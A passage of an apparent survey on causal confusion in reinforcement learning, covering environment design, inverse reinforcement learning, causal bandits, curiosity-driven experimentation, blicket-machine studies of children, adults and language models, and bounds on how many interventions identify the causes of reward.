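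In the maze experiments, the standard adversaries couldn't find any distinguishing levels when the training distribution contained none. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only if its edits could create such levels, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner. Whoever writes the edits has to include that option. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, other methods are necessary, such as having the agent ask a mentor when it is unsure.

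Randomising as much of the training environment as possible does not always help. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) found that randomisation helped a robot only when the sampled settings overlapped enough with the test settings, and that randomising irrelevant features could make performance worse. Such variation should be harmless in theory, but the robot has to learn to cope with all of it from a limited amount of training.

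Another response is to have a program generate the environments. *SPADE* (2026) uses a regret-based score to train an environment designer that writes each environment as executable code. The code can introduce objects and rules that no one listed as factors to vary, so it could include a green parcel. But the designer might still make every parcel brown.

*Seeing is not Believing* (2023) reports that even when agents can intervene, they cannot fully eliminate confounding between different parts of the state they observe. For example, the robot can choose where to leave parcels, but that doesn't change the colour of any box.

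### A good policy can leave the reward unknown

Training on varied levels produces a policy that earns reward reliably, without necessarily identifying what the reward depends on. Suppose the robot chooses at each porch whether to leave a parcel, there is no penalty for leaving one, and the simulator randomly turns the light on or off. Leaving a parcel every time is then optimal under all four rules in the first section's table. It earns a reward everywhere under "M" and "M or L", earns every available reward under "M and L", and makes no difference under "L".

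A robot that always delivers has zero regret, so a regret-seeking adversary has nothing to correct. The robot's records would include parcels on lit and dark porches but no empty mats. If it was rewarded in both cases, the records would fit both "M" and "M or L". This ambiguity doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until someone gives it control of the light. Under "M or L", it could then earn the reward by turning on the light and keeping the parcel.

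Finding the rule that determines the reward requires choosing environments for what they reveal about that rule. Choosing them this way is particularly useful in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner has no reward signal and has to work out what a person wants by watching her act.

### Choosing environments to learn a demonstrator's reward

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behaviour fails to determine a reward. The first is harmless, because rewards that differ only in scale and zero point lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states, for example, are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is the choice of environment. If someone always walks to square x by a route that passes through square y, she may value only x, or she may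 also value y, but less. Rearranging the walls can show which is true. If she goes to y when it is 4 steps away and x is 11, she values y.

They prove that a learner with complete freedom to design environments needs very few of them. The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. Pair up the candidates, and let the demonstrator in each state either stay or move to the other state in its pair. Her choices eliminate half of the candidates at a time, as in a knockout tournament.
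2. Measure every other state against those two. In each state, offer her a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Adjust the probability after each choice.

Suppose the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0. If she stays in her current state rather than take a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state and a 50% chance of the worst, her current state is worth at least 0.5. If she then accepts a gamble with a 75% chance of the best state, her current state is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, and a single environment can offer a separate gamble in every state.

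For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). With 16 states, four environments are enough to identify the best state, and four more to identify the worst. Another six narrow each remaining reward to a range of width 1/64, so the midpoint of that range is off by less than 0.01.

This requires moving the demonstrator between any two states at will and seeing what she would do in every state. Amin and Singh acknowledge that such control is unrealistic, so they also tested a learner that could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the simulated demonstrator, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner kept track of every reward function consistent with her behaviour and chose each maze to rule out as many as possible, even if she responded in the least informative way.

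After 25 mazes, the largest error in its estimate for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. It matched the random method's final accuracy after 16 mazes. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings left an error above 5. The random methods appeared to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

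In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also let the learner add known rewards to a task. A person who values a state at 0.6 will stay there if the penalty is 0.5 but leave if it is 0.75. The learner can adjust the penalties for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations it needs to identify the person's reward to accuracy ε grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

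If the learner can't choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward. Amin and colleagues prove that it can still limit its serious mistakes, those that lose more than ε in value, to a number that grows as d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of quantities to learn. But if the same task keeps repeating, the learner can copy the first demonstration, make no further mistakes and learn nothing more about what the person values.

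Adding rewards doesn't help either if the environment never separates the features. Suppose every route the courier could take passes as many lit porches as porches with parcels. A courier who cares only about parcels then values each route exactly as much as one who cares only about lights. Paying extra for some routes affects both couriers equally, so the learner can't tell from their choices which one it is watching. It can tell them apart only in a new environment, such as one with a parcel on a dark porch.

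### When each demonstration is costly

Random variation is cheap when a program does the acting, but an expert's time is not. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments in which the learner's current beliefs about the reward would lead to the worst results. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret given those beliefs. They then show the expert the environment in which this lowest regret is highest:

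max over environments [ min over policies ( expected regret ) ].

Here the regret comes from not knowing the reward. An unsolvable environment has no regret under any belief about the reward, so the method avoids it. The method also doesn't waste demonstrations on details of the reward that would never affect behaviour.

In one test, an expert had to reach any of three goal squares in a maze while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze she always went to the nearest goal, so the learner found only that one. When the learner could move obstacles between rounds, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some were impossible to solve, which wasted the expert's effort.

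Kleine Buening and colleagues then tried harder tasks with continuous movement. Each method learned a reward from 50 demonstrations, and a new policy trained on that reward in unfamiliar versions of the task. The table gives average scores, where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the expert's.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
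| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in almost every case. The evidence for choosing those environments carefully is weaker. Choosing carefully helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer, though the standard error for the chosen environments there was 12 points. Random environments did slightly better in the other two tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the environments differed only in physical properties such as gravity and the robot's body. Random changes to these may reveal about as much as chosen ones, whereas a well-placed wall in a maze can force the expert to show a preference she would otherwise never reveal.

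In the continuous maze, more demonstrations did not significantly improve the method that used one environment, while the method that chose new environments improved steadily and levelled off at around 65% of the expert's performance after 25 demonstrations.

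## Agents that design their own experiments

An agent could in principle create the informative situations itself, without a designer or an expert, but maximising reward often doesn't require this. Suppose the porch has a motion sensor that turns the light on whenever the robot puts down a parcel. Each evening the robot can either put down a parcel or press the light switch, and exactly one of the two features, parcel or light, causes reward. Putting down a parcel produces (1,1) and earns a reward whichever feature is the cause. Pressing the switch produces (0,1), which would show the robot which feature is the cause but earns nothing if it is the parcel. A robot that only maximises reward will put down a parcel every evening and never learn which feature causes the reward.

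*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a blicket machine, a toy from developmental psychology. The machine lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, it needs either any one blicket or two together. An agent rewarded only for lighting the machine would always put every block on it, because that works under either rule.

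### When learning the causes costs reward

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, prove that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses some variables, sets their values, and observes the reward and all the other variables. It may know that the reward has k parents, but not which variables they are. The proof uses a world of on-off variables in which the agent can set k of them at a time:

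1. Every variable is off unless something switches it on.
2. Switching on the first k variables also switches on all the others.
3. That action has an expected reward of 1, and every other action has an expected reward of 0.

The only action with a high reward always leaves every variable on, so its results fit any choice of parents. To find out which variables affect the reward, the agent has to switch on other groups of k variables and see whether the reward arrives. It gives up a reward of 1 on each of those tests. The porch with the motion sensor is the same construction with two variables and k = 1.

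If the probability of naming the wrong parents after T rounds falls as fast as exp(−T^α), regret must grow at least in proportion to T^α. This is roughly because, with noisy rewards, N tests cannot push the probability of error much below exp(−cN), where c depends on the noise. Reaching an error probability of exp(−T^α) therefore takes T^α tests, up to a constant factor, and each test gives up some reward. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 tests. With α = 1, the tests take up a fixed share of the rounds, so regret never levels off.

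This is less of an obstacle if the designer needs only a fixed level of confidence. Suppose the robot's reward reading is wrong 10% of the time. The majority result of eleven tests is then wrong only 0.03% of the time, and the robot forgoes at most eleven rewards to run them, however long it works. Still, an agent that cares only about reward under fixed conditions doesn't need to identify the parents. Shahverdikondori and colleagues' algorithms skip that step, and reduced regret by up to a factor of 20 compared with existing methods.

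The construction is deliberately extreme. Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect a weaker conflict if every variable sometimes takes each of its values by chance, because the agent then sees informative situations while taking the best action. A motion sensor that sometimes failed would help the robot in this way, as would a blown bulb.

The theorem counts reward only under the conditions in which the agent learns, but those conditions may change. Suppose the light is the cause of the reward and the motion sensor breaks permanently. A robot that once tested the switch can press it and keep earning reward, while one that never did will keep putting down parcels without reward. If the second robot is still learning, it may lose only a few evenings of reward before it discovers the switch, so knowing in advance is worth little. The knowledge is worth far more if training has ended and the policy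 is fixed, or if a single failure would be serious.

Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found causal confusion in agents that learn from their own actions and traced it to the policy that collects the data. When exploration was insufficient, the confusion affected even algorithms with a proven limit on how many steps they spend acting far from optimally. That limit holds only in the environment where the agent learns, and Lyle and colleagues report that even mild changes to the environment could cause catastrophic failure.

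### Paying an agent to refute its own model

One remedy is to reward the agent for testing causal hypotheses. Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy in which the agent tests such hypotheses by acting, and it avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, tried several ways of rewarding these tests.

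The agent plays a small grid game. Its health falls at every step, so it has to eat to stay alive. It can also collect keys and use them to open chests for a reward. On two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The food sensor sometimes shows food where there is none, so "food and a key" predicts a rise in health better than "food" does. A model trained on these episodes learns that keys help to restore health. To correct this error, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without a key.

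The method works in a loop:

1. Collect episodes and fit a causal model that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier. A penalty keeps the number of arrows small.
2. Write a reward for behaviour that might prove the current model wrong.
3. Train the agent on that reward, add its episodes to the data, fit the model again and repeat.

Volodin and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, and f̂ᵢ is the value the model predicted.

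| Version | What the agent earns | For keys and health |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | fᵢ − fⱼ, if the model claims that i raises j | Hold keys while health is low |
| Node | More reward the closer fᵢ is to a chosen value, with a term for keeping the rest the same | Hold no keys, and otherwise behave as before |
| Loss | The sum of (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² | Do whatever the model predicts worst |

The node version comes closest to an ideal intervention. Volodin and colleagues first tried to keep the other features the same by penalising changes in those features' average and variance. This failed because the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics. Keeping a scaled-down version of the previous reward worked better.

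#### When random behaviour is enough

Some environments don't require a specially designed reward. Volodin and colleagues prove that a random policy is enough to identify the correct causal graph if that graph predicts everything perfectly, every other graph makes errors under some policy, and the learner always finds the best fit. A random policy takes every possible sequence of actions with some probability, so every wrong graph eventually makes errors. The correct graph never does, so even rare errors are enough to rule out a wrong graph.

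The situation is different when even the correct model makes some errors. One of their examples can be adapted to the porch setting. Suppose a parcel sensor misses a share p of parcels, while on the evening round the light matches the reward perfectly. The robot can also reach a dark porch where parcels earn a reward, but only by making n correct choices in a row. A robot that picks randomly between two actions at each step gets there with probability about 1/2^n.

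Let q be the share of rewarded rounds that take place on the dark porch. A linear model that predicts reward with the smallest average squared error then gives the sensor a weight of

w = q / (p + q − pq).

If p is 5% and n is 10, q is about 1 in 1,000 and w is about 0.02, so the model relies almost entirely on the light. More random rounds would not help, because q would stay the same. If a policy goes to the dark porch half the time, w rises to 0.95. With a perfect sensor (p = 0), w is 1 for any q above zero, so rare visits are enough when the correct model makes no errors.

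Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right causal graph as the one with the smallest error under the worst policy. A model that relies on the sensor has an error of 5% wherever the robot goes. One that relies on the light is perfect in the evening but always wrong on the dark porch, so this definition favours the sensor.

#### What the game showed

On a small map with a new random layout in every episode, agents found the correct graph whether they played randomly or for the game's own reward. On the two maps where keys and food went together, both kinds of agent almost always failed. Volodin and colleagues ran each version ten times on one of these maps, with 0, 5 or 20 rounds of intervention. With more rounds, the edge and loss versions took fewer episodes at the median to find the correct graph for health, and the loss version did best. On the other, larger map, agents never found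 the correct graph without interventions, and they did better with more of them.

The edge and node versions found the correct graph quickly once they picked the right target, but picking it was the hard part. The loss version avoids that choice, but some prediction errors come from noise that no model could predict. A robot rewarded for those errors might keep watching a flickering bulb.

The game was also easier than most real problems because a hand-written program supplied the features, including combinations such as "food and keys". The true cause of health was among them from the start, so the agent only had to find the situation that ruled out the false one.

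### Causal curiosity

*Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2021) used a reward that doesn't depend on any task. A simulated three-fingered robot hand handles one block at a time. The robot can track how each block moves but can't directly observe its mass, size or shape, which vary between blocks. It applies the same sequence of actions to every block and earns more reward when the resulting movements fall neatly into two groups.

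Formally, the agent looks for actions that minimise

L(M) + L(O | M),

where O is the recorded movement, M is a model that sorts movements into two groups, and L is the length of the shortest description. The form of M is fixed, so only the second term depends on the actions, and the agent's reward is −L(O | M). The idea is that an outcome takes longer to describe when more hidden properties influence it. How far a block slides after a push depends on its mass, friction and shape, but whether a clean grasp and lift raises it depends only on its mass.

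Suppose an agent has six blocks, three light and three heavy. A lift raises them by 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0 centimetres, while a push moves them by 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1. If description length is roughly approximated by the total squared distance from each group's average, the lift scores 0, because the blocks within each group rise by the same amount, and the best split of the push scores 16. The agent therefore learns to lift. Doing nothing would produce an even simpler record, but Sontakke and colleagues count a property as a causal factor only if some sequence of actions separates the groups by a minimum distance.

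Once the agent has sorted the blocks by mass, it looks for a new experiment within each group, where mass varies less. This resembles varying one factor at a time, except that the agent can't set a block's mass. It instead selects blocks that it believes are alike, so any errors in the first sorting carry over to the next.

The robot learned to grasp and lift blocks without any reward for lifting, and in some runs it used a wall for support. To tell cubes from spheres, it learned a gentle push that made the spheres roll. It learned to lift when the only measurement it received was a block's height, and tested mass by pushing when it received only the block's horizontal position.

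These behaviours took about 2.5 times fewer steps to learn than similar ones trained with a reward for the task. They were also a useful starting point for later tasks. Experimenting first and pursuing the task afterwards worked better than adding the curiosity reward to the task's reward, which Sontakke and colleagues think created competing objectives.

#### Causes of motion and causes of reward

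Causal curiosity identifies the factors that affect how the blocks move, which may not be the factors that affect reward. A parcel's weight changes how it responds to lifting, so the agent can discover weight even if it has no effect on reward. The porch light may determine whether a reward arrives, but a parcel moves the same way in the light and in the dark, so the agent could not discover the light by sorting movements.

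Learning about reward requires another step after the experiments. In later tests, Sontakke and colleagues gave a policy the labels from the experiments, such as heavy or light, and trained it on a task's reward. One task was to put a block in a particular position, and another was to stack two blocks. Averaged over ten runs, policies with the labels handled unfamiliar masses and sizes better than policies without them.

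Even then, weight may be only an indirect cause of reward, because a heavy block at the base helps keep a tower standing.

#### Curiosity about new things

In reinforcement learning, curiosity usually means a bonus for reaching new states or for outcomes the agent failed to predict. Causal curiosity rewards orderly outcomes instead of surprising ones. Neither is designed to find out what causes reward, although seeking novelty can reveal it by accident. The porch has only four possible situations, so a robot that sought new ones would soon try a parcel in the dark. But with 30 yes-or-no features there would be more than a billion situations, and a novelty bonus would reward finding a new colour of doormat at least as much as finding a dark porch.

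Information gain measures how much a test narrows down the possible explanations. If N explanations fit before the test and N′ fit after it, and all are equally likely, the gain is log₂(N/N′) bits. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, tested agents on a text version of the blicket machine with eight objects. Of the factors they examined, information gain best predicted whether an agent would identify the blickets. The number of different situations an agent visited was a weaker predictor.

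### How children and adults experiment

Children keep exploring the blicket machine after they have made it light up. Kosoy and colleagues gave 85 children aged four and five a virtual machine and three blocks, two of which were blickets, and asked them to work out how the machine worked and make it go. On average, the children lit it in under 30 seconds but played for about three minutes in all. They played for about as long when one blicket was enough to light the machine as when it needed two.

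Some of the children had first watched one machine that needed a single blicket and another that needed two. Of these, 71% produced enough evidence to identify the blickets and the rule, compared with 32% of those who had seen an ambiguous demonstration. Knowing which kinds of rule were possible evidently helped them choose tests.

A program that planned the shortest series of tests needed about 3.5 on average, fewer than the children used. But it considered only rules about which blocks were on the machine. About two-thirds of the children tried the same blocks in a different order, and many repeated a test they had already done. Kosoy and colleagues suggest the children were checking whether order or chance mattered. Those tests are wasted only if someone has already ruled out both possibilities, and a robot on an unfamiliar porch could not rule them out beforehand.

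Adults have trouble recognising AND rules, where two causes have to be present together. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 adults on a similar machine with four objects. A third chose their own tests, and another third watched the tests and results of a partner from that first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead of their own.

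Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Each watcher saw the same evidence as their partner, so the advantage did not come from better data. People may interpret a result more easily when they chose the test to answer their own question. Only 12% of those who proposed tests but saw other results identified the right objects. The mismatched results may have confused them, so this figure is weaker evidence that planning a test is useless without seeing its outcome.

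#### Why AND rules take longer to find

People in the active group used 9.6 tests on average under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the AND rule requiring more evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that AND rules are inherently harder, because a program that always chose the most informative action needed about as many actions for either rule.

The order of the tests can explain much of the difference. Suppose there are four objects, and A and B are the blickets. Testing each object alone takes four tests. Under the OR rule, A and B each light the machine while C and D do not, which leaves only one explanation. Under the AND rule, none of the four tests lights the machine, so it could still require any pair, any three or all four objects, which makes 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 possibilities.

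Starting with all four objects and leaving out one at a time reverses the result. Under the AND rule, the machine goes dark when A or B is missing and stays lit when C or D is, so four tests leave only one possibility. Under the OR rule, it stays lit every time, and eleven possibilities remain. Samiei and colleagues observed that the average adult began with single objects and gradually moved to pairs, which suits OR rules. The porch robot starts from records in which every feature is present, so removing one feature at a time would be a natural way for it to experiment.

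### Language models as experimenters

Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models on the machine, with 24 trials under each rule. The table shows how often each model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
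| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Every model did worse under the AND rule, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues note that even strong models generally stay below the top human performers under the AND rule. They define top performers as people who got everything right, which makes the comparison less informative. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

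A wrong answer can come from poor tests or from poor reasoning about good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues separated these causes by giving language models the complete record of tests from a program that always chose the most informative action. This improved every model's answers under the AND rule, so poor tests were part of the problem. Most models still made mistakes, and some still did better on OR rules than on AND rules. When they chose their own actions, some models explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random.

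Their remedy makes the model's assumptions explicit. The model lists possible explanations, and the method discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. The model then chooses actions that should eliminate as many explanations as possible. With enough explanations, the models explored better and did as well on AND rules as on OR rules. In the robot's case, it would list "M and L" as a possibility before choosing the next test, even if "M" seemed much more natural.

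A model can also avoid tests that might prove its favourite explanation wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this tendency by having language models alternate for 45 turns between guessing the machine's rule and testing it. It calculates the ratio of tests that are incompatible with the current guess to tests that are compatible. If the robot's guess is "L", leaving a parcel on a dark porch is an incompatible test, because the robot expects no reward there.

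#### Where the skill comes from

Agents can learn how to experiment without running experiments themselves during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents learned by imitating recorded experts who first experimented and then pursued a goal. When the agents could later act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in training. This matters for language models, which learn largely from text that people have written. However, this kind of learning depends on the recordings containing a strategy that transfers to new situations. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier agents that learned the causal structures in their training but failed on new arrangements.

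A language model can also get better at choosing experiments through practice. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions on a simulated system. At each step, the model proposes four interventions, such as do(X₂ = 1.3). ACE tries each one on a copy of a separate learner, which predicts how the system behaves. It scores each intervention by how much the learner's error falls, with small bonuses for variety and for targeting poorly understood variables. ACE then carries out the best intervention and trains the language model to prefer it over the worst.

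Rewards for information shrink as the learner improves, and training on comparisons avoids this problem. Two tests might reduce the error by 1 and 0.5 early on, but by only 0.002 and 0.001 later. The first test still reduces the error twice as much as the second, although both rewards are 500 times smaller. A standard reinforcement-learning method that used the size of the rewards did about as badly as choosing interventions at random.

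In a system of five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 2.21 for random interventions and 1.99 for a method that calculates which experiment should be most informative. One variable had two direct causes, and ACE made 99.8% of its interventions on those two. Concentrating on the direct causes is also a sensible way to study a reward that depends on both a parcel and a light.

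ACE also handled a misleading correlation in a chain of three connected oscillators, where the outer two moved in step although neither affected the other directly. Keeping the middle oscillator fixed breaks the correlation, and ACE directed 62% of its interventions there. Its average error in estimating the connections was 0.042, compared with 0.245 for random interventions.

The results were less stable in a system of 30 variables. ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95 over three runs, compared with 5.80 for random interventions, but its average error had risen to 4.13 by the end of training, with a standard deviation of 3.61.

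The comparison counts only the interventions that ACE carried out, not the trials of all four proposals at each step. These trials are easy to run in a simulator, but on a real porch each would be another experiment. They don't seem to explain ACE's advantage, because random proposals with the same trials lowered the error only to 2.10 on the five-variable system.

More importantly, Cooper and Velasquez gave ACE the causal graph from the start. ACE had to learn the strength and form of each effect, but not which variables affected which. In the porch example, this would be like telling the robot that both the parcel and the light affect the reward and asking it to find out whether the rule is "M and L" or "M or L". A robot that didn't know whether the light affected the reward would first have to learn the graph.

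## How many interventions are needed

An experimenter can count the interventions a method needs in three ways. She can count distinct interventions, such as do(M = 1, L = 0), or how many times she repeats each one to average out noise, or the questions she asks a person. In the porch example, two distinct interventions might each need 400 repetitions if the reward is noisy, while the designer could answer two questions in a minute.

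These counts are easy to confuse. *FOCUS* (2026) points out that most graph-based methods assume perfect knowledge of how the system behaves under each intervention, so their bounds leave out repetitions. Two other figures are not counts of distinct interventions. The tens of episodes in de Haan and colleagues' imitation tests were runs of candidate policies, and the 1% to 10% shares in the maze experiments measured how common informative situations had to be.

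### Learning the whole graph

The classic bounds give the number of experiments needed to find every causal arrow among N variables. Eberhardt and colleagues proved that if each experiment randomises a single variable, N − 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the number drops to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For eight variables, the bound is seven experiments in the first case and four in the second.

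The proof proceeds one pair of variables at a time. Between X and Y there may be an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, or no arrow.

| The experiment randomises | What it shows about the pair |
|---|---|
| X but not Y | Whether X directly affects Y, but not whether Y affects X |
| Neither | Whether an arrow joins them, but not always which way it points |
| Both | Nothing |

To determine how two variables are causally related, the experimenter can randomise one of them in one experiment and neither in another, or randomise each in turn.

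With eight variables, she first randomises four of them. Next she randomises two from that half and two from the other half, and then one from each of the resulting quarters. These three experiments split every pair at least once. But she randomised one variable all three times, so she needs a fourth experiment in which she only observes. With seven variables, three experiments are enough because she can avoid randomising any variable every time.

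Equipment may limit how many variables she can randomise together. If the limit is k and k is less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues' bound is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k.

For 16 variables, this gives 7 experiments with four variables at a time, compared with 15 for one at a time and 5 with no limit.

The worst case requires both a dense graph, with an arrow between every pair of variables, and bad luck in the order of the experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the average case, with single-variable interventions chosen at random. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows left with the wrong direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In sparse graphs, this share need not shrink, but it varies less and less from one graph to another.

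Eberhardt and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data. They also assume perfect data, and call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical". Finally, they assume faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly, as speed and battery use did for the robot in the earlier example. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) relies on a weaker version of this assumption, but its algorithm uses on the order of N² interventions, some of them on N − 1 variables at once.

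Hidden common causes raise the number of experiments needed, but Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would still be enough for N variables, or 2 log₂(N) experiments that each intervene on many variables. Consistent with the first number, *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that intervening once on every variable identifies the paper's target graph, even with hidden variables and biased selection, and that in the worst case no variable can be left out.

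### Asking only about the reward

Someone who wants to know what causes reward can ignore most of these arrows, but that does not always reduce the number of interventions needed. *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) describes graphs in which a single intervention would confirm all the relevant arrows if the answer were already known. Finding those arrows without knowing the answer may take as many interventions as there are variables in the smallest set that includes at least one end of every relevant arrow.

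Finding the causes of reward is easier than working out a causal graph in general, because the reward comes after the situation that earned it. Any causal arrow between a feature of that situation and the reward must point towards the reward, so the experimenter only has to find out which arrows exist. If she can set every candidate feature, she can randomise them all independently at the same time, so a single design is enough in principle, however many features there are.

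Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so an experimenter can try every combination only if the list of features is short. The number she has to try depends on how many of the features affect the reward and how their effects combine.

The easiest case is when a single feature causes reward. With eight features, for example, the records might show a reward when all eight are on and none when all are off. The experimenter numbers the features from 000 to 111 in binary. In the first test, she turns on the features whose first digit is 1 and turns off the rest, and in the next two tests she does the same with the second and third digits. Each result shows whether the cause has a 1 or a 0 in that position, so three tests are enough to identify it, and 20 would be enough for a million features.

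Any strategy based on yes-or-no answers needs at least three tests here in the worst case, because two answers can distinguish only four possibilities. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) uses the same argument to show that any non-quantum method needs on the order of log n queries, even when the rule is known to consist of a single feature.

### One cause, one variable at a time

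Often an experimenter can set only one feature at a time. Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, give a search method for this case that doesn't need to know the graph. It uses the fact that changing a feature also changes whatever that feature affects:

1. Pick a remaining candidate at random, change it, and record which other features change and whether the reward does.
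2. If the reward changes, remember this candidate and keep only the features that changed along with it.
3. If the reward stays the same, discard the candidate and every feature that changed along with it.
4. Continue until no candidates remain. The last one remembered is the direct cause.

Suppose eight features form a chain, A → B → … → H, and H causes the reward. If the search happens to start with D, then E, F, G, H and the reward all change, which eliminates A, B and C. If it then picks G, only H remains, and a third test confirms that H is the cause.

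Konobeev and colleagues derive the exact average number of distinct features that the search tests. Write P for the direct cause and A(X) for the set containing X and everything that affects X, directly or indirectly. The average is

Σ 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|,

summed over all candidates X, where △ picks out the features that belong to one set but not the other. Changing a feature that affects X but not P, or P but not X, removes X from the candidates. The search therefore tests X only if it picks X before any of those features, and in a random order the chance of that is one divided by the size of the group.

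In the chain ending in H, the group for H has one member, the group for G has two, and so on up to eight for A. The average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8, or about 2.72. If the features have no links, every group except P's has two members, and the average is 1 + 7/2 = 4.5. The formula also gives the other values in this table.

| How the eight features are linked | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Seven separate features each affect the cause | 1.88 |
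| A chain that ends in the cause | 2.72 |
| A chain that begins with the cause | 3.59 |
| No links | 4.5 |
| The cause separately affects the seven others | 8 |

In the last case, the search has to test every feature. Each of the seven effects changes whenever the cause does, so each could be the true direct cause until a test changes it alone. In the first two cases, the search averages fewer than the three tests that halving needs, because each test also shows which other features change. With bad luck, it could still test all eight features in the chain ending in H by picking them in order from A to H.

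Konobeev and colleagues prove that no method restricted to single-variable interventions needs fewer interventions on average if the features' labels give no information about their positions in the causal graph. The average depends on how the features are linked, and the differences grow with the number of features. With 1,000 features, the average is about 7.5 interventions for a chain ending in the cause and 500.5 for unlinked features.

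If the reward has several direct causes, the search finds one, holds it fixed and starts again. This matters when one cause affects another, because otherwise the search couldn't show whether the upstream cause also affects the reward directly. But each new search has to try every combination of values of the causes found so far. After three yes-or-no causes have been found, that means eight combinations for each value of each feature it tests.

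### Causes that work together

The search assumes that changing any feature upstream of the reward shifts the average reward by some minimum amount. This assumption can fail. Suppose a robot earns a reward when a stairwell lamp is on. The lamp has two switches, one on each floor, and is on when exactly one of them is up.

If people flip the upstairs switch at random, the lamp is on half the time whether the downstairs switch is up or down. Randomising either switch alone therefore shows no effect on the average reward. Konobeev and colleagues' search would discard both switches and report no cause, although together they fully determine the reward.

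Changing one switch while keeping the other still doesn't fully show how the two work together. If both switches start down, raising either one turns on the lamp. An experimenter who tested only these changes would conclude that either switch is enough and wrongly expect a reward with both up, so she also has to test that combination.

Theorists call a rule that depends on at most k of n yes-or-no features a k-junta. A membership query asks for the outcome in one fully specified situation, so it can be an experiment or a question to a person. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, collect and improve bounds on how many queries identify such a rule exactly, ignoring constant factors:

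| Strategy | At least | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, or adaptive without randomness | 2ᵏ log n | k 2ᵏ log n |
| Adaptive and randomised | k log n + 2ᵏ | k log n + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) |

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of features, n, appears only in a logarithm, so irrelevant features add few interventions. The number of relevant features, k, has a much larger effect, because a rule on k features has 2ᵏ separate answers to find. With 1,000 features, 5 of them relevant, and base-2 logarithms, the lower bounds are about 320 and 82 interventions.

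The proof of the bound for strategies without randomness resembles the problem with the porch records. Suppose every query so far has returned "no reward", and no query has included some pattern of values on some k features. The rule might then be "never reward" or "reward only that pattern". To rule out every rule of the second kind, the learner has to cover every pattern on every group of k features.

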